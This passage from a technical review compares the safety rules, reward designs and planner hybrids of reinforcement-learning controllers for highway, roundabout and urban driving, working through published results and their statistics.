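In the first condition, the rules slowed the car by 0.09 metres per second. Over a minute, that is 5.4 metres, or about a quarter of a second. Across all 400 runs, driving without the rules saved about 99 seconds and led to 11 crashes, or one crash for every 9 seconds saved. The true saving may be smaller, because speed differences this small could be due to chance. The difference in crashes is less likely to be, since a split of 11 to 0 would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

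The reward may still have favoured the version that crashed, even though the added risk gained the car almost nothing. Suppose the car lost those 5.4 metres by spending 1.8 seconds at 18 metres per second instead of 21. It would lose 8.1 points per run, while two crashes in 100 runs at 21 points each would take off only 0.42 per run. Unless the crashes put the car several metres inside the minimum distance, where the closeness term grows quickly, the reward did little to encourage slowing down to prevent them.

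The crashes weren't necessary for speed, either. In a simpler simulator, where the other cars never changed speed or lane, Makantasis and colleagues compared the policy without the rules to dynamic programming, which calculated the best sequence of actions for the whole minute using the same objectives and perfect knowledge of the traffic. Dynamic programming had no collisions at any of four traffic densities and drove at the desired speed for 72 to 87 per cent of the time. The policy drove at that speed for 56 to 73 per cent of the time and crashed twice in 100 runs at the highest density, which was denser than its training traffic. Perfect knowledge of the traffic isn't available on a real road, and the calculation was too slow to use while driving.

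### What the safety rules assume

Before each action, the filter compares the car's headway with a minimum of

$$\rho_s=\frac{2\,(v-v_{\text{lead}})}{b}$$

where $b$ is the car's hardest braking. If the headway is too short, the car brakes until it matches the leader's speed. It may not move into a lane where the vehicle behind is faster, or where the gap to the vehicle ahead fails the same test.

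The rule is strict when the car is closing on its leader. If the car is travelling at 21 metres per second, closing at 5 metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the rule requires a headway of 2 seconds, or 42 metres. Braking to the leader's speed would use up only 2.5 metres of that gap. But when both cars travel at the same speed, the required headway is zero, so the rule permits steady tailgating. Makantasis and colleagues assume that vehicles on a highway don't stop suddenly, but the safe gap derived earlier is needed for sudden stops.

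As in the ramp study, SUMO's other drivers braked to avoid collisions, so the filter's crash-free record depends on other drivers yielding and drivers ahead not making emergency stops. Even under those conditions, a controller that crashed in 0.7 per cent of runs would have about a one in twenty chance of completing 400 runs without a crash.

In that traffic, the learned policy with the rules and SUMO's own driver model both avoided every collision, but the learned policy was 2 to 12 per cent faster. Its advantage was largest where the slow vehicles were slowest, because it was better at getting past them.

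### Eleven networks and a safe distance

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) built safety into both the reward and the choice of action. They tested the resulting controller in CARLA on two-lane and three-lane roads and on ramps. Speeds were low for a highway. The controlled car had a top speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the surrounding traffic started at 5 to 6 metres per second.

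The method has four parts:

- A safe-distance rule checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in the current and neighbouring lanes. It assumes that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can.
- A reward machine, a small flow chart that decides which reward applies, sorts each moment into one of four states. The car is either keeping or changing its lane, and its gaps are either safe or unsafe.
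- Mapping functions adapt the two-lane method to other roads. They split a three-lane road into two overlapping pairs of lanes, for example, and count a vehicle that straddles a line as being in both lanes.
- A set of 11 DQN networks chooses between speeding up, slowing down, holding speed and changing lanes. If the safety rule rejects the first network's choice, a network trained without that action chooses next, and then one trained without either rejected action.

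The reward is $v/v^*$ in a safe state and zero in an unsafe one. The target $v^*$ is usually 10 metres per second, but it drops to the leader's speed when the leader is close and one of the neighbouring gaps is unsafe. A car stuck behind a vehicle doing 6 can then earn the full reward at 6, so it has much less reason to force its way into the next lane. (As printed, the formula pays even more for driving faster than the leader until the gap becomes unsafe.)

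On the ramps, a collision also subtracts 320 points. A run has at most 320 steps of an eighth of a second, each worth at most about 1 point, so the penalty about equals the maximum reward for a run. Driving at 10 metres per second instead of 6 gains about 2.2 points a second when $v^*$ is 10. The car would have to drive at the higher speed for 143 seconds to offset the penalty, compared with 2.5 seconds in Highway-Env.

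The safe distance may be less cautious than it sounds. Yan and colleagues use the same symbol for a driver's reaction time and the simulator's step of 0.125 seconds. If the two are equal, and both cars travel at 10 metres per second and brake equally hard, the following car needs a gap of only 1.25 metres, while a human driver who takes a second to react would need 10 metres.

### When other drivers cut in

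Yan and colleagues trained the controllers among 24 vehicles spaced 10 to 20 metres apart. They then tested them on two lanes at six traffic densities, ranging from 8 vehicles spaced 20 to 30 metres apart to 44 vehicles spaced 5 to 10 metres apart. The surrounding drivers included aggressive, normal and cautious ones.

In a harder set of tests, vehicles in the next lane could swerve into the controlled car's path as it approached. Aggressive drivers swerved with a probability of one in nine and cautious drivers with a probability of one in 27, while normal drivers never swerved. The average across the three styles is about one in twenty.

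The table gives the percentage of test runs without a collision. The plain DQN had a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. The Lagrangian version used an automatically adjusted penalty for risk, and the takeover version switched to a standard car-following formula in unsafe situations. The filter went through one network's actions from highest-ranked to lowest until it found a safe one.

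| Task | Plain DQN | Lagrangian | Takeover | Filter | Filter with mappings | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6 | 96.9 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Merging | 97.3 | 57.1 | 48.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Exiting | 62.1 | 40.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Two lanes, cut-ins | 5.0 | 37.9 | 78.1 | 38.0 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| Merging, cut-ins | 62.0 | 48.7 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 88.5 | 95.4 |
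| Exiting, cut-ins | 27.5 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 85.8 | 92.7 |

Yan and colleagues describe the plain DQN as fast but increasingly dangerous as traffic gets denser, which fits the reputation of learned controllers. The full method stayed nearly collision-free at every density and kept a competitive speed. They plot these speeds but don't list the values. Ten people driving in a motion simulator were moderately fast to fast, with uneven safety.

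A speed reward alone can't explain why the plain DQN crashed in over 90 per cent of its two-lane runs. The policy from 2019 also had a strong incentive for speed, with a collision penalty worth only seconds of delay, but it crashed in 2 to 4 per cent of runs without its rules. The traffic and simulators differ, but the plain DQN had evidently learned very little about driving, as it crashed in every training run on this task. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same failure in a policy that always ended in a collision without a safety check but learned to drive well with one.

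On the exit task, the takeover version avoided collisions in 97.8 per cent of runs but took the exit in only 0.1 per cent. The full method took it in 80.2 per cent and had no collisions.

During training, the full method had no collisions on any of the six tasks, even with cut-ins, while the plain filter crashed in a quarter to four-fifths of runs with cut-ins. The full method then crashed in 5 to 7 per cent of test runs on the same tasks, which is odd because training adds random actions that should make driving harder.

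On three lanes, the full method averaged 7.34 metres per second in ordinary traffic without a collision. When other cars cut in, it slowed to an average of 6.69 metres per second but crashed in 13.4 per cent of runs, with the same reward. Its collision-free record therefore depended on other cars staying in their lanes.

The safety rule may have contributed to these crashes. If one vehicle cuts in too close ahead while another is too close behind, the rule forbids the car to slow down, to protect it from being hit from behind. If the car can't change lanes either, it has to hold its speed and could hit the vehicle in front. For example, a car doing 10 metres per second, 5 metres behind one doing 6, would hit it after 1.25 seconds. Yan and colleagues don't count crashes into the vehicle in front separately from crashes in which the car is hit from behind.

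They also tested the method on two lanes with cut-ins, removing one part at a time. Without the reward machine, the share of collision-free runs fell from 92.9 to 87.1 per cent. It fell to 38.8 per cent without the extra networks and to 37.7 per cent without the mappings. Changing the reward therefore affected collisions much less than changing how the controller checks and replaces unsafe actions.

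### One curve or better controllers

Speed and safety might trade off along a single curve, so that a faster controller always crashes more and the reward only determines where on the curve it falls. Alternatively, most published controllers might lie well inside the Pareto frontier, the curve on which no controller can become faster without becoming less safe. A better design could then improve both speed and safety.

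At some point, a car must give up some safety to go faster, because it needs more room to stop at 30 metres per second than at 20. But the dynamic-programming result shows that the 2019 policy could have improved on speed or safety without giving up any of the other, and its safety rules removed the crashes while barely reducing speed.

A similar veto made the car faster in *HighwayLLM* (Yildirim, Dagda and Fallah, 2024), which used a DQN policy to choose lane changes and a car-following formula to set the speed. When a language model had to agree to each lane change, the average number of collisions fell from 3.84 to 0.28, and the average speed rose from 100.8 to 111.3 km/h. The surrounding traffic replayed real recordings, so the improvement didn't depend on other drivers braking when the car cut in. However, the language model was slow, taking 2.9 seconds to answer.

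Raising the collision penalty can also reduce collisions without leaving the car stuck. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trained PPO drivers with three different weights on collisions and on leaving the road, and tested them in nine-second scenes based on recorded traffic. The share of runs with a collision fell from 4.4 per cent at a weight of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent at 0.5 and zero at 3.0. The success rate rose from 95.6 per cent at the lowest weight to 99.8 per cent at the highest. But these results don't include speeds, and the driver with the highest weight may have driven more slowly.

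Data from real automated cars are weaker evidence for the second reading than they seem. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) scored recorded moments of driving for safety, efficiency and interaction with others. Only 43 moments, or 0.23 per cent, were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other moment matched or beat them on all three scores. These moments averaged 0.92 for safety and 0.94 for efficiency, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for the rest. However, selecting Pareto-optimal moments favours high scores, and a car on an empty road can be fast and safe without a better controller.

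A convincing test would keep the traffic fixed, train the same kind of policy several times at each of many weights on speed, and plot crash rate against average speed. Researchers would then add a safety filter and plot the curve again. If the two curves coincide, the filter only makes the car more cautious, as a lower weight on speed would. If the filtered policies crash less at the same average speed, then changing the weight alone did not achieve the lowest crash rate possible at that speed.

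Two papers cover parts of this test. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) trained two DQN policies on a four-lane Highway-Env road, one with only a collision penalty and one with a speed reward as well. Comparing their crashes would isolate the effect of the speed reward at one weight, but the car can't see vehicles behind it, so either policy could change lanes into the path of a faster vehicle. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) traced a range of trade-offs between a truck driver's time and energy use, keeping only policies that drove without collisions. Removing the safety filter left fewer collision-free policies, because the filter had made more of the fast and slow options safe.

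The curves would also have to be measured in traffic that doesn't yield. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests its policy in three kinds of traffic: learned drivers, drivers who follow a standard reactive model, and cars that hold their speed whatever happens. It reports no collisions or failed merges in the first two, where the other drivers react to the controlled car.

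Such a test would need far more runs than most of these studies used. Distinguishing a 1 per cent crash rate from a 2 per cent rate with reasonable reliability takes about 2,300 runs per controller. It would take more to separate rear-end crashes in which the controlled car hit the car ahead from those in which it was hit from behind.

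## Entering a roundabout, where a planner can stall

A car entering a roundabout has to give way to traffic already on the ring. As on a ramp, it needs a long enough gap, but the other cars are constantly turning, and any of them may exit before reaching the entry where the car is waiting. In the tests by Sha and colleagues, the planner timed out in 3 of 25 roundabout scenes, while the learned controllers never did.

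A forecast that assumes every vehicle will keep its present speed and heading quickly becomes wrong on a curve, because the predicted path runs off the ring in a straight line. On a ring with a radius of 20 metres, a car moving at 6 metres per second is 3.6 metres from its predicted position after two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. After five seconds the error is 21 metres. The forecast can show a car cutting across the entry road when it is staying on the ring, or leaving the roundabout when it is about to pass the entry.

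The gaps are also short, and a stopped car needs a longer gap than a moving one. A car rolling at 6 metres per second covers the first 10 metres in 1.7 seconds, while a car accelerating from a standstill at 2 metres per second squared takes 3.2 seconds.

Uncertainty about who will exit makes many usable gaps look closed. Suppose cars arrive at random, at an average rate of $q$ per second, and the waiting car needs a gap of $T$ seconds. The average wait for such a gap is

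$$\frac{e^{qT}-qT-1}{q}$$

If cars reach the last exit before the entry every two seconds on average, and half of them leave there, one car passes the entry every four seconds on average. With $T=4$, the average wait is 2.9 seconds. A planner that has to treat every car as staying would wait 8.8 seconds on average, and one that also required an extra second of margin would wait 17.4.

Nadar and Härri, in *Optimizing Roundabout Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning with Safety and Comfort Constraints*, trained a model to predict whether a car will exit, based on its position in its lane, its heading and its distance to the exit. On a two-lane roundabout in CARLA, the prediction stayed ambiguous until about 15 metres before the exit. At 25 km/h, that gives a waiting car roughly two seconds' notice. They studied only cars in the outer lane and report training rewards, not how much waiting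 the predictions saved.

### From no safe path to a standstill

Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, use "action freezing" to describe what happens when a planner stops for a long time because it can't find a feasible path. Their own planner works as follows at each step:

1. It generates candidate trajectories. Each combination of a duration, an end position and an end speed gives one smooth curve.
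2. It predicts the other vehicles' paths from their present motion and marks every candidate that conflicts with one.
3. It chooses the lowest-cost candidate for driving on. If it finds no suitable one, it looks for a trajectory that slows the car to a stop. If that fails too, the car makes an emergency stop.
4. A car-following formula then caps the acceleration, so that the car doesn't run into a queue ahead.

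Slowing down makes the next attempt harder. If cars pass the entry at random, one every two seconds on average, 43 per cent of the gaps last the 1.7 seconds that the rolling car needs, but only about 20 per cent last the 3.2 seconds it needs once it has stopped. If the car slows for a forecast conflict that never happens, it can miss a gap it could have used and have to wait for a longer, rarer one.

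Waiting can also create risks. If an automated car has begun to enter the roundabout when its last acceptable path disappears, it may stop with its front in the circulating lane. Its hesitation could then cause a rear-end crash, because a driver behind who saw it set off may now be watching the circulating traffic and run into it.

### A network that decides when to act

Li, Wu and He kept this planner as the fallback in a hybrid controller and added two networks, both trained with SAC. The "actor" outputs an acceleration along a fixed path. The "timing taker" takes the traffic state and the actor's output as input, and outputs the number of steps, $T$, over which to apply that acceleration.

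To train the timing taker, a program runs a parallel simulation in which the car shifts from the planner's acceleration to the actor's over $T$ steps. If acting at once brings the most reward, $T$ should be 1. A large $T$ means the traffic doesn't yet suit the actor's acceleration.

On the road, the car doesn't carry out this gradual shift. It uses $T$ to decide how much weight the actor's choice gets at the present step:

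$$a=\beta\,a_{\text{actor}}+(1-\beta)\,a_{\text{planner}},\qquad \beta=\frac12\left[1+\frac{\tanh\!\big(\omega(\tfrac1T-\tfrac12)\big)}{\tanh(\omega/2)}\right]$$

The constant $\omega$ controls how sharply the weight $\beta$ falls as $T$ increases. With $\omega=6$, chosen here for illustration, $\beta$ is 1 when $T=1$, 0.12 when $T=3$ and below 0.05 from $T=4$, so the car mostly follows either the actor or the planner. But when $T=2$, $\beta$ is one half for any $\omega$. If the actor wants to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and the planner wants to brake at 3, the car brakes at 0.5, which neither takes the gap promptly nor stops the car before it.

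The researchers first trained the actor alone, then the timing taker, and then alternated between them. The reward is 20 points for arriving and −20 for a collision. At every other step, the car receives

$$0.5\times\min\!\left(\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}},\,1\right)$$

Like Highway-Env's formula, this one subtracts a minimum speed, so the car earns more total reward by driving faster, even without discounting. Over a route of fixed length, and below $v_{\max}$, this is equivalent to a penalty of $0.5\,v_{\min}/(v_{\max}-v_{\min})$ per step.

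### Eleven seconds saved at the roundabout

Li, Wu and He tested the hybrid in SUMO at an intersection without lights and at a roundabout. The simulated drivers chose whether to go or yield based on what the automated car would probably do and how long they had already waited. Some also gave weight to the other car's interests.

The comparison included four learned controllers with limits on risk. CPO (constrained policy optimization) applies the limit to each update of the policy. PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag use an automatically adjusted multiplier, like the one described for the ramp, and SAC-PID is a version of SAC-Lag that adjusts the multiplier more steadily. The comparison also included SAC-Lattice, a simpler hybrid whose learned policy could choose the planner's action as one of its options. Each controller drove 2,000 test cases per site.

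| Controller | Intersection: success | Intersection: time | Roundabout: success | Roundabout: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 76.9% | 11.9 s | about 84% | 15.4 s |
| PPO-Lag | 73.9% | 10.3 s | about 80% | 15.4 s |
| SAC-Lag | 82.8% | 9.2 s | about 87% | 19.2 s |
| SAC-PID | 81.0% | 9.2 s | about 91% | 19.3 s |
| Planner alone | 89.6% | 11.3 s | 79.7% | 27.3 s |
| SAC-Lattice | 80.8% | 8.5 s | 86.8% | 16.4 s |
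| Timing-aware hybrid | 88.1% | 8.5 s | 91.2% | 16.1 s |

(The approximate values follow from the percentage gains that the paper reports for the hybrid.)

At the roundabout, the hybrid cut the planner's crossing time by 41.1 per cent, or 11 seconds, and succeeded more often. At the intersection, it was 25.4 per cent faster than the planner, but its success rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, a relative drop that Li, Wu and He report as a 1.8 per cent loss of safety. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eight. If it is real, the hybrid's failure rate rose by about half a percentage point for each second saved, close to what the intersection reward examined earlier would justify.

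Only the planner did worse at the roundabout than at the intersection. Every learned controller and both hybrids did better, even though new cars entered the road network every 1.2 seconds on average instead of every 1.8. Li, Wu and He blame the planner's decline on the curved road, the smaller space and the number of places where paths meet, all of which make prediction harder. The results table doesn't separate collisions from timeouts, so we can't tell how many of the planner's failures were due to stalling.

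At the roundabout, PPO-Lag succeeded about as often as the planner but took little more than half as long. SAC-PID, the best learned controller there, took three seconds longer than the timing-aware hybrid. Their success rates differed by no more than chance could explain, so the hybrid's advantage was speed rather than safety.

The hybrid still relied heavily on the planner, which received an average of 66.3 per cent of the weight across all time steps at the roundabout. This suggests that the planner didn't need replacing for most of the drive. The actor mattered in the short periods when the car had to commit to a gap. In one example, a stopped car on the ring blocked the car behind it, leaving a gap between them. The planner braked throughout, while the hybrid accelerated tentatively several times and then drove through.

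In the last second before a collision, the planner's share rose to 87.2 per cent at the roundabout and 85.9 per cent at the intersection. Li, Wu and He see this as evidence that the controller becomes more cautious when danger is near. It also means the planner was largely in control in most of these crashes, though the actor may have already put the car in a position where the planner couldn't prevent a crash.

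Two failures they describe support the first half of that reading. At the intersection, the planner predicted that a car waiting at its stop line would stay there, and braked too late when the car pulled out. At the roundabout, the planner missed a conflict with a car moving almost parallel to its own. Neither crash involved a learned policy hitting the car ahead to save time.

### Late answers and forbidden positions

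*Learning the References of Online Model Predictive Control for Urban Self-Driving* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports two other ways a planner can fail. Four controllers each made 100 runs in CARLA on a three-lane ring road, which is a long outer road and not a roundabout. In each run, the car had to pass six others.

| Controller | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed | Solving time |
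|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, hard constraints | 64% | 24% | 12% | 5.32 m/s | 0.132 s |
| Planner, soft constraints | 75% | 25% | 0% | 5.97 m/s | 0.076 s |
| Learned policy | 74% | 26% | 0% | 8.25 m/s | – |
| Hybrid | 90% | 10% | 0% | 8.36 m/s | 0.038 s |

The planner with hard constraints took 0.132 seconds on average to solve each problem, longer than its 0.1-second time step, so its plans were typically late and based on outdated traffic positions. A more likely cause of both planners' collisions is the forecast, since both predicted that other vehicles would hold their speed and heading. Wang, Peng and colleagues attribute the hard-constraint planner's collisions to the delay, but the planner with soft constraints crashed just as often although it finished well within the time step. At 5.32 metres per second, the car also travels only 0.7 metres in 0.132 seconds, though individual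 solutions may have taken much longer than the average.

The solver was also slower than it needed to be, because Wang, Peng and colleagues removed the hard-constraint planner's "warm start" to make the comparison fair. Planners commonly use a warm start, beginning each search from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one.

The timeouts have a different cause. A hard limit on the car's sideways position $y$ requires

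$$y_k\le y_{\max}\quad\text{at every step }k\text{ of the plan}$$

Suppose the car is 0.3 metres past the edge of the road and can move back only 0.1 metres per step. It will still be 0.2 metres outside at the next step, so no plan can satisfy the constraint that it stay on the road. The problem is therefore infeasible, and the car stays stuck even though steering back would be easy.

A soft constraint avoids this by allowing a violation $s_k$ and adding a penalty for it to the cost:

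$$y_k\le y_{\max}+s_k,\qquad s_k\ge 0$$

The planner can then choose the plan that returns the vehicle to the road fastest. In these tests, softening the constraints eliminated the timeouts and left the collision rate essentially unchanged.

The learned policy drove 55 per cent faster than the hard-constraint planner and crashed about as often, 26 times in 100 runs compared with 24. The hybrid drove slightly faster than the learned policy and crashed 10 times, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. In the hybrid, the policy chooses a reference position, heading and speed, and the weight of each, and the planner computes the motion. This planner limits only speed, acceleration and steering. Because it has no collision constraint, it solves quickly and traffic can't make its problem infeasible.

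The learned baseline is the hybrid with its planner removed, so the two presumably shared a reward, which was lenient on collisions. The listed penalty for a collision is 100 points, but training capped every penalty at 5. Since the car earns a point for each metre of progress, the collision penalty equals the reward for 5 metres of driving. Most of what the car loses in a crash is the reward for future progress, worth up to about 80 points at 8 metres per second with the study's discount factor of 0.99, if each decision lasts 0.1 seconds. The two controllers had collision rates of 26 and 10 per cent with the same incentives and at nearly the same speed, so the difference must come from their design.

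Planners tend to take longer to decide in heavier traffic. Redmill, Zhang and Yurtsever (2025), in *Integrating Occupancy Grids with Spatial-Temporal Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Vehicle Control*, tested a tree-search planner, which simulates many possible sequences of manoeuvres and keeps the most promising. At a two-lane roundabout, it needed more time for each decision as the number of incoming cars rose, and with a fixed time limit it succeeded less often.

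Some learned controllers also stalled there. With three or four incoming cars, a policy trained to imitate recorded driving slowed to a stop. So did one trained with conservative Q-learning, which learns from recordings and assigns low values to actions that rarely appear in them. Both learned from a fixed dataset, whereas an SAC policy trained by driving in the simulator slowed down at first and then recovered.

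Tree search can also do well when the planner doesn't have to guess what other drivers intend. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent MCTS for Safety-Critical Coordination in Mixed-Autonomy Roundabouts* (2025) reports no collisions at an average speed of 5.31 metres per second on a two-lane roundabout where every car was automated.

### A tightening band and a safety barrier

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that earlier hybrids suffer from a mismatch, because the learned policy produces a single target while the planner optimises a whole trajectory. To keep the planner close to the policy's output, their design uses a PPO policy that outputs a speed and a curvature, and a program extends these into a reference trajectory for the planner to follow.

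The planner pays a penalty for tracking error, the difference $e$ between the planned and reference values of speed or heading. The error has to stay inside a band whose width $p$ shrinks during the run:

$$p_{k+1}=w_k\,p_k+(1-w_k)\,p_\infty$$

Here $p_\infty$ is the final width, and the policy chooses $w_k$, which controls how fast the band tightens. With a symmetrical band of $\pm p$, the penalty is based on

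$$\zeta=\frac12\ln\frac{1+e/p}{1-e/p}$$

This value grows without limit as the error approaches the edge of the band. A speed error of 0.45 metres per second gives 0.23 when the band allows 2 metres per second, but 1.47 when it allows only 0.5. The planner can therefore deviate from the policy early in the run but has to follow it more closely later. Outside the band the formula is undefined, so a sudden change in the policy's target speed could make the planning problem infeasible again.

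A final layer checks the planner's command with a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of how far the car is from danger. Li, Zhang and colleagues draw an ellipse around each vehicle and define $h$ as the distance between the ellipses minus a required minimum. The car is safe while $h$ is at least zero. At each step, the filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

$$h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)\,h_k,\qquad 0<\gamma\le1$$

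The safety margin may thus shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of its current size per step. With illustrative values of $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.1-second steps, a car 10 metres from the limit may move at most 1 metre closer in the next step, and a car 2 metres away at most 0.2 metres. If every step satisfies the condition, the margin never falls below zero.

The guarantee holds only if the car can meet the condition. With these values, a car closing at 5 metres per second at the edge of what the filter allows has to brake at about 5 metres per second squared, which is realistic. At 10 metres per second, it would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the car slow down sooner but rules out more entries. The filter also has to predict where the other vehicle will be one step later.

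When the filter changes a command substantially during training, the program adjusts the policy towards the corrected motion, so the policy can learn to propose manoeuvres that need less correction.

The researchers compared six combinations of these parts in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The discomfort score measures sideways acceleration, and lower is better.

| Controller | Success | Sideways discomfort |
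|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 67.50% | 2.216 |
| Policy and planner | 63.75% | 3.077 |
| Policy, planner and filter | 77.50% | 2.863 |
| The same, with reference trajectories | 38.75% | 2.697 |
| The same, with the tightening band instead | 90.00% | 2.229 |
| Full method | 96.25% | 0.690 |

Adding an ordinary planner to the policy, with reference trajectories but no tightening band, halved the success rate even though the collision filter was active. The filter covers only the distance to other vehicles, so it doesn't ensure that a car gets through the roundabout. The failures may have included timeouts or cars leaving the road.

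The band made the largest difference, raising success from 77.5 to 90 per cent on its own. The further rise to 96.25 per cent is less certain. These rates come from smoothed training records, and all six are multiples of 1.25 per cent, which is consistent with averaging over 80 episodes. If so, a difference as large as that between 90 and 96.25 per cent would occur by chance about one time in five. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs.

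The reward is again a poor predictor of the outcome. It gives up to 1 point per step for speed, plus points for progress, and subtracts only 5 for a crash, so five steps at top speed offset the explicit penalty. Li, Zhang and colleagues scored all six controllers on this reward and found success rates from 39 to 96 per cent, but they don't report crossing times. The full method changed lanes gradually and at lower speeds than the baselines, so some of its success may have come from taking longer.

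## Learned drivers trained at scale with other rewards

Most of the learned controllers discussed so far were rewarded for speed or penalized for taking time. If reinforcement learning were dangerous in itself, controllers trained without these rewards or penalties should crash about as often. Three studies from 2025 trained controllers on a larger scale with quite different rewards.

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an end-to-end driver, a network that takes camera images and outputs the car's movement. They recorded 2,000 hours of human driving and picked out 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They rebuilt each clip with 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns camera footage into a scene that a virtual camera can view from new positions. They trained the driver in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337.

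The reward consists of four penalties:

- hitting a moving road user
- hitting a stationary obstacle
- straying more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took
- pointing more than 40 degrees away from the human driver's heading

Any of the four ends the episode. No term rewards speed, progress or arrival. Discounting doesn't encourage haste here, as it does under most rewards, because there is no reward to collect sooner and later penalties count less.

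This reward gives the car no reason to move. The program measures how far the car strays from the nearest point on the human's path, so a car parked on that path would never incur the third penalty. The car keeps driving mainly because of imitation learning. The network learned to copy the recorded drivers before reinforcement learning began, and Gao and colleagues then mixed in one imitation step for every four reinforcement learning steps.

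### What made RAD safer

The table compares RAD with three published drivers trained by imitation and with versions of RAD that used only one kind of training after the initial imitation stage.

| Driver | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a deviation from the human's path or heading |
|---|---|---|
| GenAD (imitation) | 34.1% | 29.1% |
| VAD (imitation) | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| VADv2 (imitation) | 27.0% | 24.3% |
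| RAD, imitation only | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| RAD, reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| RAD, four to one | 8.9% | 6.3% |

RAD crashed in about 30 of the 337 scenes (9 per cent) and VADv2 in about 91, the threefold difference that Gao and colleagues report. RAD trained by imitation alone already crashed less than VADv2, so part of the difference comes from the network. Reinforcement learning accounts for the larger part, so here it made a driver safer. But Gao and colleagues appear to have chosen the four-to-one mix on the same 337 scenes. Mixes of two to one and eight to one had crash rates of 13.7 and 12.5 per cent, so the 9 per cent may be partly luck.

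Besides the penalties, Gao and colleagues added a direct training signal for how the policy should change its actions. After a collision ahead, for example, the signal makes slower actions more likely, and after a collision with an obstacle on the left, it makes steering right more likely. With the penalties but without this signal, the policy crashed in 24.9 per cent of scenes, no better than with imitation alone. With the signal but without the standard PPO objective, it crashed in 18.7 per cent.

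The study's nine measures don't include speed or arrival time, so RAD may have become safer partly by driving more slowly. The study also did not compare RAD with a planner. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes drivers dangerous whatever the reward, but it can't show what effect a time reward would have had.

### Subtracting a penalty or multiplying by a factor

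A driver that has to reach a destination usually needs some reward for progress, and the designer has to decide how danger reduces that reward. Suppose a car earns 1 point per second for each metre per second of speed. Over 20 seconds, a car driving safely at 10 metres per second earns 200 points, while one that drives at 15 and crashes at the end earns 300 before any penalty. Subtracting 50 points for the crash leaves the reckless car with 250, still more than the safe car, whereas multiplying its total by 0.5 leaves it with 150.

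With the subtracted penalty, a car that crashes needs to drive at only 12.5 metres per second to match the careful car's reward. With the multiplying factor, it needs to drive at 20 metres per second, because going faster also increases the reward lost in the crash. If the factor were zero, the crashing car could not match the careful one at any speed.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, built their reward around such factors. At each step the car receives

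$$r_t=RC_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step and each $p_{i,t}$ is a factor between 0 and 1. The factors in CARLA are:

- 0 for driving on the pavement or in lanes for oncoming traffic
- a value that falls from 1 in the middle of the lane to 0 on the lane marking, outside intersections
- a value that falls from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it
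- 0.5 if a one-second forecast, with every road user holding its speed, predicts contact
- between 0.5 and 1 for uncomfortable driving, depending on how many of six limits the car exceeds

The episode ends if the car collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or stop sign, strays 30 metres from the route, or stands still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and zero otherwise.

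Completing a route gives at most 100 points, however fast the car drives. Before discounting, saving time therefore adds nothing to the reward, while any added crash risk lowers the expected reward. Jaeger and colleagues note that the reward doesn't encode the value of arriving sooner, which they leave to the discount factor.

### What a second is worth under CaRL's reward

The discount factor encourages more haste than this design suggests. It is 0.99 per step, with ten steps per second. On a 1-kilometre training route each metre is worth 0.1 points, so a car driving steadily at 10 metres per second, far from the end, has about 10 discounted points ahead of it. Waiting for one second reduces this to 9.04. A crash loses all 10 points and 1 more. Going a second sooner therefore pays if it adds less than

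$$\frac{10-9.04}{10+1}\approx 8.7\%$$

to the crash risk. That is far above the 0.45 per cent that the intersection reward allowed before discounting.

The factor for a predicted contact makes most such gambles not worth taking. In CARLA, it halves the reward for 500 steps, or 50 seconds, which covers nearly all the discounted future reward. A near miss that triggers it loses about 5 points. A car would have to wait almost seven seconds to lose as much, so forcing its way in to save one second isn't worth a near miss.

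This protection doesn't cover steady tailgating, which a time-to-collision forecast can't detect. It also weakens towards the end of the route, because little reward is left to lose.

Jaeger and colleagues encountered this second weakness in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded city driving, where each scene lasts 15 seconds even if the car completes its route early. They found that planners trained with PPO drove aggressively for short-term progress and put less emphasis on avoiding collisions. In response, they gave progress only 40 per cent of the weight and spread the other 60 points evenly over the run as a survival bonus, so a crash after 10 seconds forfeits 20 points from the bonus alone. This is direct, if informal, evidence that a progress reward can make a learned driver reckless when it loses little future reward by crashing. They give no crash rates without the bonus, and they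 changed two things at once, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Faster than the rules, with twice the collisions

Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL's policy with PPO for 300 million steps in CARLA, about 8,300 hours of driving. They tested it on 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, with sudden hazards and other traffic at up to 80 km/h. The driving score, out of 100, is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

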